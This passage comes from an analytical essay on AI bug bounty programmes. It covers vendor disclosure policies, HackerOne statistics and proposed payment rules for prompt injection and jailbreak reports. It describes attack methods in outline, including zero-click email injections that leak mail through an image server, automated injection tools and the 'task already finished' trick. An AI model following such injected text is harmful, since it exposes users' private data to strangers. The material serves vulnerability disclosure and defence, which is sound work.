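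The researchers found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Only 48, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws or AI products in their policies. They divided the relevant passages from those 48 policies into 422 units, each expressing one idea, and labelled them by theme. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 units and mostly agreed (a kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). One of the two then labelled the rest.

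Model makers did best, with about half mentioning AI in their policies and only 8% lacking a reporting channel, compared with 68% of the data science platforms. The sample leaves out most companies that only add a third-party chatbot to an existing product. The team's preliminary look at such companies suggested that their policies didn't yet mention AI.

A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, yet the company patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. The study counts 115 vendors that accept reports but don't mention AI, and only seven that explicitly refuse reports about AI. A researcher who finds a prompt injection in a product from one of the 115 has to submit it to find out whether it qualifies.

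### Which flaws vendors accept

The table gives the study's counts for some of the flaws that policies mention by name.

| Flaw named in the policy | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
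| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The order is what Google's and Microsoft's rules would suggest, but the percentages are sensitive to small changes. If two more policies had accepted jailbreaks instead of excluding them, the share would have been 45%. The counts also come from the minority of vendors that discuss AI, and model makers account for 60% of the AI flaws mentioned.

The same attack can also fit more than one row. A stranger's email that gets an assistant to forward sales figures is a prompt injection if the policy describes the method, and a data access flaw if it describes the result. Every policy that listed the result accepted it, while four of the 14 that listed the method did not. Piao and colleagues take this as support for the view that AI security is just security, although they suspect that many vendors that don't address the question haven't considered it.

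When vendors explained an exclusion, they most often said the flaw had no demonstrable impact (eight mentions) or the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five said the problem couldn't be reproduced consistently. Only two said it couldn't be patched, which was OpenAI's main argument and one of Google's.

The counts in the table describe policies at one time, so they don't show whether vendors have changed their position on jailbreaks. The team also traced older versions of the policies, which show companies adding AI to their rules. Seven companies made AI-related changes in 2023, at least 20 did in 2024, and more than 15 did in the first eight months of 2025. These changes are not necessarily a shift away from jailbreaks, since a company that added prompt injection in 2024 may never have paid for a jailbreak.

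The earliest dates in that history are for a "special note on prompt injection" in Asana's policy, which the study dates to March 2020 in one passage and June 2020 in another. Both dates are probably wrong, because people only began using the term "prompt injection" in 2022.

Prices also show no clear preference. The team found 33 programmes that publish what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty use the same prices as for other flaws, nine pay more and four pay less. The nine pay more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, often because the company classes its AI product as a core asset. No programme offered more for an AI flaw than its top award for an ordinary one. The comparison groups all AI flaws together, so it can't show whether an injection earns more than a jailbreak.

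### Why recorded incidents look different

One of the study's findings suggests that bounty programmes have the wrong priorities. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures submitted by journalists, users and researchers. As of December 2024 it held 1,130 incidents, about 320 of which involved vendors whose policies mention AI. The team concluded that most of the incidents concerned content safety problems, which few programmes accept as flaws.

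Discrimination and toxicity made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, for a total of 41%. Elsewhere the study gives a figure of 47% for toxic content and false information, but neither figure is a majority. Failures and limitations of AI systems, which need not involve harmful text, made up 25% of the incidents, and breaches of privacy made up 11%.

The database also accepts many incidents that no bounty programme could treat as an attack. For example, a chatbot can give a false answer to an honest question without anyone having jailbroken it or exploited the application. People are more likely to record visible failures that make the news, as Piao and colleagues acknowledge. A company can fix an injection flaw without telling anyone, and a victim may never notice that their assistant has sent out a file.

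The December 2024 cut-off matters even more, because the database can contain almost nothing about the later attacks on connectors and coding agents. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024, and Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. The database is therefore poor evidence about which kind of attack is more dangerous now, though it is good evidence that model output caused many of the failures people noticed through 2024 and that bounty programmes paid for few reports of it.

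### HackerOne's count of AI flaws

HackerOne, the platform that Anthropic used for its classifier tests, publishes yearly totals across its customers' programmes. Its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) records a 210% rise in valid reports of AI flaws and a 540% rise in valid reports of prompt injection for the year to June 2025.

The sums were small. HackerOne's customers paid more than $2.1 million for AI flaws, according to SecurityBrief, out of $81 million for flaws of all kinds. In the same year, they paid $7.6 million for insecure direct object references, the old type of flaw that exposed McHire's applicants. AI flaws made up about 2.6% of the total, roughly half of AI's share of Google's bounties in 2025. The amount paid for AI flaws had risen 339%, which implies that it was a little under $500,000 the year before.

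A large percentage increase can come from a small starting number. If a platform receives 50 reports of prompt injection one year and 320 the next, that is a 540% rise, but a few enthusiastic researchers could supply most of the reports.

HackerOne divides AI flaws into safety flaws, which involve harmful content such as offensive language or instructions for weapons, and security flaws, which harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. In its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2024), 55% of AI reports concerned safety. Safety reports earned an average of $401, and security reports $689. A year later, HackerOne attributed 65% of the growth in valid AI reports to security and 35% to safety.

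If there were 100 reports in the first year, 55 on safety and 45 on security, growth of 210% would add 210 reports, about 137 of them on security. Security's share would then rise from 45% to about 59%. This is some evidence of a shift, though HackerOne may not have counted the same way in both years. But reports on safety would also have more than doubled, so researchers didn't abandon jailbreaks.

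Even the security figures may include some jailbreaks. HackerOne sorts AI flaws by OWASP's list of risks, and OWASP classes jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. The 540% figure could therefore include reports from people who got a chatbot to break its rules in their own session, as well as from people who stole someone else's email.

### Slower growth in the 2026 edition

HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026) puts the two-year growth in valid AI reports at 222%. If HackerOne counted the same way as in 2025, then for every 100 valid AI reports in 2024 there were 310 in 2025 and 322 in 2026. Most of the growth would then have come in the first year. Growth in the second year would be about 4%, less than the 9% rise in valid reports of all kinds, which reached 92,194. However, HackerOne may have changed its method, since some of its category names have changed.

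The report singles out three kinds of AI flaw. Valid reports of system prompt leaks rose 557%, misinformation 455% and improper output handling 264%. Improper output handling is a fault in the application, which uses the model's output without checking it, as LangChain's code did. The other two mostly concern the text a model produces. Microsoft doesn't pay for system prompts, and Google wouldn't pay a user who got a false answer out of Gemini, but other companies evidently accept such findings, since these reports were counted as valid. Their rapid growth is the opposite of what a simple move from text to actions would produce.

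Customers paid $89.1 million in total that year. HackerOne's summary doesn't include the amount paid for AI flaws, so it is unclear whether AI's share rose above 2.6%.

The growth in reports also depends on how many companies invite people to test AI. The 2025 edition counted 1,121 programmes with AI, up 270%. HackerOne said in its press release that they all had AI in scope, but Williams, in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, explains that the figure also includes programmes without AI in scope that had received a valid AI report. On these numbers, the number of programmes grew 3.7-fold and the number of reports 3.1-fold, so the average programme received about 16% fewer AI reports than before.

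HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, gave a different figure in the interview *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026). She said that programmes with AI in scope had doubled in two years while valid AI reports had risen 222%, which would mean about 61% more reports per programme. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they use different definitions of the programmes or many companies withdrew AI from their scope. It is still uncertain whether researchers now find more flaws in each AI product or simply have more products to test.

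HackerOne's totals show that many more companies have opened AI products to outside testing, and in its surveys the share of researchers who test AI rose from 9% to 19% in a year. The totals don't measure how often criminals attack these products, because a bounty platform counts the reports that researchers submit and customers accept.

HackerOne also sells testing of AI systems. Its 2026 summary puts the 222% figure next to a link to that service, and the company cited the 540% figure when it launched a product for testing prompt injection. HackerOne could choose which figures to use and tended to lead with the most alarming, though that is no reason to think the numbers are false.

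### The flood of AI-written reports

All of these counts exclude invalid reports, which became a serious problem for bounty programmes as researchers began using AI to look for flaws. Most of those flaws are in ordinary software, so a rise in AI-assisted reports is separate from a rise in reports about AI products.

Wordfence, which sells security for WordPress websites, asks researchers whether they used AI. Its *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share who said yes rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% the following spring. The true share may be higher, since some researchers probably don't admit using AI.

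Many early AI-assisted reports were worthless. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer program curl, said in May 2025 that he had yet to see a valid AI-assisted report and would ban anyone who submitted "AI slop". According to HackerOne's *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, he had changed his mind by April 2026, when the slop had gone and good reports, almost all prepared with AI, were arriving faster than ever.

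The Internet Bug Bounty, by contrast, paused new submissions because it had received too many AI-generated reports (Paganini, 2026, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*). In March, Google warned of a surge in such reports, including some about invented bugs and others about bugs with little impact (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Google's open-source programme began requiring stronger proof for some tiers, such as a patch that the project had already accepted (quoted in Briefly's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*). This evidently wasn't enough, because Google suspended product reports to the programme in October.

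Valid reports create work too. HackerOne found that customers were fixing critical flaws 61% faster than two years earlier, yet the number of valid reports awaiting a fix had grown 131%. Security leaders told the company that validation alone took an average of 30 hours for a critical finding.

Raw AI output can need a lot of checking. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. An outsider paid per report has less reason to do that checking before submitting.

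### How GitHub and Google changed their terms

GitHub first responded by asking for better evidence. In May 2026 it said that a report must include a working demonstration of the harm and is incomplete if it says only what a flaw "could lead to". GitHub allows researchers to use AI if they check the results. A minor finding that leads to a fix but poses no significant risk now earns GitHub merchandise instead of money.

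In July GitHub (2026) split its bug bounty programme into a public programme and a permanent invitation-only one. Anyone can still report a flaw, but a critical flaw now earns $10,000 in the public programme and at least $30,000 in the invitation-only one. Researchers can qualify for the invitation-only programme with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings. Newcomers without a good record on HackerOne can submit up to four reports while they build one.

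Lower public awards may drive away good researchers as well as bad ones. HackerOne examined 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a programme cut its bounties by at least 20%, comparing the 12 weeks before each cut with the 12 weeks after. Valid reports fell in 73% of the programmes, and by an average of 22%. HackerOne has an interest in high bounties, and programmes that cut them may have made other changes at the same time. GitHub hopes the invitation-only awards will keep the researchers it most wants.

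Google's spring changes to its Chrome and Android programmes followed similar reasoning. AI can now write a long explanation of a bug at almost no cost, and Google's own tools can explain a bug and suggest a fix. Google therefore prefers a short report containing little more than a reproducer (a file or set of steps that triggers the bug). The base award for a memory bug in Chrome is now $500, with more for bugs that an attacker could reach and exploit in practice. At the same time, Google raised its top Android award from $1 million to $1.5 million. That award is for an attack that targets a Pixel phone's security chip, needs no action by the owner and persists on the device.

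### What stricter proof means for injections

GitHub's May rules also narrowed what it will pay for in AI products. Under its "shared responsibility" model, users are responsible for the risk of injection in content they choose to give an AI tool, because they decided to trust that content. GitHub's examples of risky content include a crafted issue and untrusted code that a user asks the tool to analyse.

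Read literally, GitHub's position would exclude the attack on the Pacman repository, in which the user asked Claude to look at the open issues. 0DIN, however, gives a malicious issue reviewed by an agent as an example of its most valuable kind of attack. GitHub's position makes sense for someone who downloads a stranger's program and runs it. It is less convincing for a maintainer, whose job is to read issues from strangers and who can't know in advance whether to trust them. An attack on an agent that runs automatically on each new issue, like the one in GitLost, should still qualify, since no user chose to show the agent anything.

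Demands for a working demonstration are hardest to meet when a flaw works only some of the time. A prompt injection that succeeds in 30% of attempts will fail three times in a row about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%). A triager who has been sorting through invented bugs may mistake a real injection that fails three times for another invented one.

Jailbreaks are even harder to check, because AI can generate any number of plausible transcripts. A researcher who reports an injection can show that a planted secret reached her server, or point to the faulty code that leaked the data. Stricter proof requirements therefore give researchers another reason to look for flaws in applications, whether or not those flaws do the most harm.

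## How scope and payment should be set

Suppose a stranger can use a zero-click email attack to make an assistant send a customer's private mail to an outside server. How much a researcher could earn for reporting the flaw depends heavily on whose assistant it is, because bounty programmes set scope and payment differently.

### The price of one mailbox leak

To compare prices, assume that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each make an assistant with the same flaw, and that 0DIN buys flaws in the product. The attack succeeds in 60% of attempts and exposes confidential mail without changing anything. Nobody has reported the flaw before, and the report is thorough. Assume also that Google counts the product as a flagship and that Microsoft rates the flaw Critical.

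| Buyer | Most likely label | Maximum award |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Leak of sensitive data from a flagship product | $15,000, before bonuses |
| Microsoft | Information disclosure | $12,000 |
| OpenAI | Third-party prompt injection | $7,500 |
| 0DIN | Theft of sensitive context | $5,000 |

Google's figure comes from Kovacs and OpenAI's from SecurityWeek. Microsoft's figure is for the consumer version of Copilot, because the published bounties for the workplace version applied only to an event that ended in March.

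0DIN's payment is the hardest to predict. Its terms, updated on 2 October, rate data theft through an application as low to medium severity, which would normally limit the award to $2,500. In April, 0DIN listed $1,000 to $5,000 for the same violation. Its *AI Bug Bounty*, as it stood in December, offers $5,000 for theft of "sensitive context" and $15,000 for "cross-tenant exfiltration", which usually means that one customer's data reaches another. The attacker here isn't a customer, so $5,000 seems the best guess. Researchers can send 0DIN a short abstract, and it promises to reply with a likely price range within three business days.

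Google pays the most because it bases the reward on what the victim loses. Microsoft's reward depends more on how the bug is labelled. If the leaked mail left through a Microsoft server, claiming server-side request forgery could raise the maximum to $20,000. OpenAI pays for prompt injections through its safety programme, which has a much lower maximum than its security programme. 0DIN doesn't make the product and wouldn't have to face the customers whose mail leaked.

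Small changes in the assumptions would reorder the table. If the victim had to click once, Microsoft would probably rate the flaw Important and pay at most $6,000. If the attack worked only 40% of the time, it would fall below the 50% threshold in OpenAI's announcement. If the email also made the assistant delete messages, Google's maximum would rise to $20,000.

Researchers usually earn much less than the maximum payout. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded six reports, with an average of $250 over the previous three months. OpenAI may have received few serious reports, but outsiders can't tell because it doesn't publish which reports it rejected or why.

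A company new to AI bug bounties might start from a template, but it should read the template closely. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty* recommends at least $5,000 for a critical flaw in an AI product with some safeguards, and $10,000 if the product has already had extensive testing. But its example table lists a higher reward for disclosing hidden system prompts or sensitive request headers ($5,000) than for disclosing another user's sensitive information ($1,500, unless the disclosure is broad).

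### Paying for the consequence or the cause

A bounty programme that pays based on the harm an attack causes requires researchers to demonstrate that harm, for example by showing a test victim's emails arriving on their own server. This lets triagers reject trivial reports quickly, which matters more now that AI-written reports have overwhelmed programmes such as Google's open-source one. It also means that a simple attack and an elaborate one are treated equally if they steal the same emails.

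The rule works poorly when a researcher finds only part of an attack. She might notice that the assistant's page loads images from a trusted domain whose server fetches any address it receives, but have no injection that gets past the company's classifier. Under a strict consequence rule she would not be paid, so she may keep quiet until she finds a working injection, and a criminal may find one first. Microsoft trusted all of bing.com for at least a year before Varonis used Bing's image search in SearchLeak. A modest payment for reporting that part of the attack might have led Microsoft to fix it earlier.

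Paying for causes also has a problem, because researchers can present almost any suggestion for making a product safer as a cause. OpenAI's refusal to pay for general improvements is a sensible limit, provided it still pays for closing attack routes that nobody has used yet.

A company could combine the two approaches by basing the size of each award on the consequence and the number of awards on the cause. A demonstrated leak would earn the full amount, but if ten emails all leaked mail through the same faulty image server, the company would pay only once. It would also pay a small fixed sum to anyone who broke a control it had publicly promised, such as "the chat page never contacts outside servers", even without a complete attack. Publishing these promises gives attackers a list of things to try, but they can discover most of the controls by using the product.

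*The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a post on the blog tianpan.co, recommends paying extra for chained findings, because researchers who can be paid for the first step of an attack have less reason to look for the rest. But if every step earns a separate award, they have a reason to split one attack into several reports. Basing a single award on the final consequence of the whole chain avoids both problems.

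### What success rate to require

Suppose the email attack works only 8% of the time. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that all of *n* attempts fail is 0.92ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success in 50 is:

1 − 0.92⁵⁰ ≈ 0.98

An attack that works 8% of the time will almost certainly get some mail out if the attacker sends 50 emails. But that success rate is far below OpenAI's 50% threshold, which the Effective Altruism Forum post calls "far too high of a burden". The post also quotes OpenAI's programme page as accepting high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke. A researcher with an 8% attack should probably submit it and cite that sentence.

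The best argument for a high threshold is the time it takes to check reports. If an attack works 8% of the time, a triager needs 36 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work once. If it works 1% of the time, the kind of attack that worried Brown and Jaycox at Google, she needs 299. At five minutes per attempt, the 8% attack takes three hours to check and the 1% attack takes about 25, and many reports will be worthless. However, a script can do most of this work, and a company can require the researcher to supply one.

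The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which may not hold. The attack might always work on 8% of mailboxes and never on the others, perhaps because it depends on a setting that few customers use. Fifty emails to one customer would then have only an 8% chance of working, while one email to each of 50 randomly chosen customers would still have a 98% chance of working at least once. The formula also overestimates the chance of success if the company blocks the sender after three emails, and underestimates it if the attacker learns from each failure.

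A November 2026 experiment shows how far the results of repeated attempts can depart from the formula. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to resist injections, then had automated attackers rewrite the injected text about 250 times for each of 40 tasks. The attackers hijacked at most 10% of the tasks on any of the three models tested this way. If each attempt had had an independent 1% chance of success, they would have hijacked about 92%. Either the chance was tiny on every task, or a few tasks were vulnerable and the others were hardly vulnerable at all. In the second case, an average success rate would be a poor guide to the risk on any particular task.

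The tianpan.co post also uses the example of an attack that succeeds 8% of the time, and says that an agent making a million tool calls a day would carry out 80,000 unauthorised transfers. That figure is correct only if the attacker's text reaches the agent on every call. The post's practical advice is better. It recommends that each report include the model version and settings, a transcript of at least one full success, and the success rate over 20 or more attempts.

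Twenty attempts are too few to reliably detect attacks that rarely succeed, since an attack that works 8% of the time will fail 20 times in a row in about 19% of tests. Fifty attempts are better, but four successes in 50 are still compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 19%. The company should also commit to judging an attack on the version that was live when the researcher tested it. HackerOne advises companies to freeze non-critical updates during a bounty, which is feasible for a two-week event but not for a permanent programme.

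Bounties would be fairer if they were based on the chance that a real attacker succeeds at least once in the number of attempts they could easily make. The post suggests paying in proportion to the success rate, but an attack that works 8% of the time is nearly as dangerous as one that works 80% of the time if the attacker can send 50 emails for free. If the attacker would lose the account after three attempts, the 8% attack has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once and the 80% attack has a 99% chance, so a large difference in payment makes sense.

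### When two prompts are the same bug

An attacker can reword an injection endlessly, so a company that paid for every working prompt could pay thousands of times for the same weakness. He et al. measured a version of this problem in automated red-teaming, where a developer uses one model to attack another and then trains the target on the successful attacks.

Researchers ran two existing attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on each tool's injections, and tested both copies with three attacks they hadn't seen. The most effective attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tests and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's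 in 27.5%.

Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that this is 19 of 40 tasks against 11, and that the team had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked. But the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the three other combinations of model and training method.

He and colleagues think the tools kept reusing a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both tools reward variety but measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer satisfied its variety check partly by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text.

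To compare the tricks, the team had a language model explain how each injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. An algorithm then looked for a small set of basic strategies that could be combined to reproduce those explanations. Another model graded how well the strategies found so far accounted for a new attack, and the team converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1. On unseen attacks on Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, while a new tool that earned extra reward for unfamiliar strategies reached about 0.60. These grades are a rough guide because they are a model's judgement and the unseen attacks all came from one family.

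A bounty programme could use the same method to group incoming reports, but it shouldn't base payment on the grouping, because reports with the same strategy may need different repairs. If one researcher hides the "task finished" trick in an email and another hides it in a calendar entry, the company may need to change two different pieces of software. One repair can also stop two unrelated tricks, if both leak the mail through the same faulty image server.

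*AutoPI* (2026) mentions a system called ASPIRE that counts more finely, treating each combination of consequence, method and environment as a separate attack. This would count the email and the calendar entry separately. However, five consequences, ten methods and eight environments would give 400 combinations, and a company could pay for many of them because of one weakness. Sorting by method also takes judgement. Under the taxonomy of injection techniques in *SoK* (2026), a message in capitals that claims an administrator's authority could count as either overriding earlier instructions or posing as an insider.

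The most useful test for duplicate reports is whether one fix stops both attacks. Until the company releases a fix, it would treat similar reports as duplicates. After that, any attack that still worked would count as a new bug. For example, Ari Marzuk found a way around Microsoft's first patch for the Copilot approval flaw, which led to a second fix with its own CVE number. The test gives companies a reason to repair the underlying fault, because after a narrow patch they would have to pay for each variation that still worked. However, a company could describe its fix as "better training" and call every injection a duplicate until its next model comes out. Counting substantially different attacks as new after 90 days without a fix would limit this.

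Programmes can also relax the rule that only the first reporter gets paid. When 0DIN receives duplicates of a medium or more severe flaw within seven days, it splits the bounty. For low-severity flaws, it pays the first reporter in full, the second 50% and the third 20%. Three friends could report the same low-severity flaw separately and collect 170% of the bounty between them. 0DIN checks government identification before paying, but that wouldn't stop real people from cooperating. They would have no such incentive with more severe flaws, because the bounty being split is a fixed sum.

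### Who pays when several companies contributed

The mailbox leak might involve a model from one company, an assistant from a second and a mail connector from a third. Each company can plausibly blame another, as the attacks on coding agents showed.

Microsoft tells Copilot researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI. That works when the flaw is clearly in the model, but an injection that hijacks Copilot may not be such a clear case. Microsoft could blame the model, while OpenAI's safety programme focuses on OpenAI's own products. Microsoft's rules would let it refuse to pay even for a serious leak, although it would probably pay anyway.

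The company that makes the application is the strongest candidate to pay. It chose the model and the connector and decided what they could do together, and its customers lost the mail. It can also usually act fastest, by removing a permission or blocking an outgoing route. If it pays the full award first and sorts out responsibility later, the researcher doesn't have to persuade three companies in turn.

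This arrangement is hard on small companies, though. A startup might pay $15,000 for a report that reveals a fault in a connector used by a hundred larger firms, which all benefit for free. If the report leads the connector maker or the model maker to change its product, that company should therefore pay an additional award. The researcher could keep this award as well as the startup's, since both companies would have made repairs. The makers of the other applications would owe her nothing unless they had made a separate mistake, so that she couldn't collect a hundred awards for one connector fault.

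If a product's makers have no bug bounty programme, a buyer such as 0DIN can pass the report on to them. If 0DIN can't reach the maker of a vulnerable application after three attempts in two weeks, it publishes the flaw within 30 days. A maker that responds has up to 120 days to fix it. For flaws in models, 0DIN waits before publishing until it judges that the method no longer has a material effect on mainstream models, which could take much longer.

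### How to score severity

CVSS works reasonably well for the mailbox leak, which would probably score about 9.3, the score Microsoft gave EchoLeak. But CVSS doesn't directly measure how often an attack succeeds, and it leaves out much of what makes an agent different from other software, such as its freedom to choose its next step.

OWASP has proposed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, or AIVSS, to fill that gap. In a 2025 draft, the scorer rates the agent on ten traits, including autonomy, use of tools, memory and unpredictability. Each trait adds 0, 0.5 or 1 to an agent score *A*. Leaving aside a final adjustment for circumstances, the result is the average of this score and the CVSS score:

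AIVSS = (CVSS + *A*) ÷ 2

Suppose the email assistant uses tools and behaves unpredictably but has limited autonomy and memory, so that *A* is 5. The mailbox leak then scores (9.3 + 5) ÷ 2, or about 7.2, and drops from critical to high. In a much more autonomous agent with an *A* of 9, the leak would score about 9.2, even though the customer would lose the same mail.

The draft makes more sense for a flaw that looks minor at first. An injection with a CVSS score of 5 would rise to 7 in the more autonomous agent, alerting the company that the agent might turn a small mistake into a larger one. But an agent's abilities aren't damage, and averaging the two lowers the score of a serious leak in a simple product. A later version could combine the numbers differently, but for now a programme would do better to score the demonstrated harm with CVSS and report the success rate beside it.

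Neither CVSS nor AIVSS works for jailbreaks. A nerve agent recipe would score 0 under CVSS, as would a napalm recipe, so its AIVSS score would depend entirely on the product's traits and not on the recipe's content. CVSS 4.0 has a measure called Safety, but Barlow explains that it covers predictable injuries from exploiting a technical flaw, not harmful text. She suggests grading reports by each company's own worst cases. That suits embarrassing output, which might harm a bank and an entertainment app very differently. A company's own losses are the wrong measure for weapons instructions, though, because most of the harm falls on other people. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking is a better starting point because it measures how much the output adds to what an attacker could already do.

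### Where jailbreaks should go

A company could exclude jailbreaks from its bounty, for the reasons Google gave. The tianpan.co post predicts that a new AI programme will receive a flood of old transcripts in its first month, and advises publishing on the first day a list of what the company won't pay for. But if jailbreaks are excluded, someone who finds a dangerous one has no good place to report it and may post it online.

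A separate track for severe misuse, like Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties, keeps the details of dangerous cases private. The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that these tracks are too narrow and too hard to join. It suggests letting newcomers qualify by trying their methods in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive. It also proposes that all the labs pay for jailbreaks that give substantial help with cyberattacks or weapons. Including cyberattacks seems right, given that OpenAI now rates its strongest models Critical for hacking.

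A jailbreak that works once in a thousand attempts is of little use to a novice, who needs reliable answers to many questions, unless one success yields all of them. The post therefore goes too far when it suggests that a single success might be enough because terrorists need only one.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that AI companies accept reports of many kinds of flaw, not just security bugs, on a standard form. Companies would give legal protection to researchers who followed agreed rules, and shared infrastructure would send each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

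Researchers need legal protection because testing a model for dangerous behaviour can break its terms of service, and testing an application can look like unauthorised access to a computer. Without a written promise of protection, careful researchers may avoid the most important tests. The tianpan.co post recommends naming the test accounts, the tools that researchers may try to misuse and the channels through which they may send hostile text. It cites HackerOne's protection for "Good Faith AI Research", introduced in January 2026, as a likely model. However, a company can't authorise tests on another company's mail server or connector.

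Broad reporting would also bring in many weak reports, and sending a working weapons jailbreak to a dozen companies increases the chance that it leaks. A company can combine the three approaches by accepting every kind of flaw through a free public form, paying for dangerous jailbreaks through a private track, and handling both separately from reports of hijacked applications. Reports on the most dangerous subjects should go only to the few people at each company who can act on them.

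### A sample scope and payment table

The table shows one defensible design for a large company whose assistant can read mail, use tools and answer dangerous questions. The payment for reporting a data leak matches Google's. A smaller company could pay a third of these amounts, which would put the payment for a leak at HackerOne's recommended minimum for a critical flaw.

| Finding | Payment | Reason | Main objection |
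|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's text makes the assistant run code or change a user's account | $20,000 | The damage may be permanent | A small change earns as much as a ruinous one |
| An outsider's text leaks a user's private data | $15,000 | Simple and elaborate routes cause the same loss | The value of stolen data varies enormously |
| An ordinary software flaw exposes many users' data | $30,000 | It works every time and a script can repeat it | It draws researchers away from flaws specific to AI |
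| The victim must click once | Half the usual award | The attacker depends on a person's mistake | People click links all day |
| The attack works only sometimes | The award times the chance of success in the tries an attacker could cheaply make | Rare successes matter when attempts are free | Someone has to guess the number of tries |
| A promised control fails, with no complete attack | $2,000 | The company can close the route before anyone uses it | Some reports will describe no practical danger |
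| A duplicate arrives before the fix | A share of one award if it arrives within seven days | Rewording doesn't reveal a new weakness | The company decides what counts as the same |
| The model or connector contributed | The application maker pays in full, and suppliers add an award if they make a fix | The researcher deals with one company first | Small firms may subsidise large suppliers |
| A jailbreak gives serious new help with weapons or hacking | Up to $50,000, on a private track | The harm could reach people who never used the product | Secrecy and vetting exclude some capable people |
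| Any other jailbreak or false answer | No money, but a public form, credit and legal protection | The company can still look for patterns | Skilled researchers have little reason to bother |

Under these rules, a mailbox leak that worked 8% of the time would earn about $14,800 if an attacker could send 50 independent emails. If the company blocked strangers after three attempts, the award would fall to about $3,300. The company could therefore reduce its payouts by limiting how much text from one stranger the assistant reads, which would also protect its customers.
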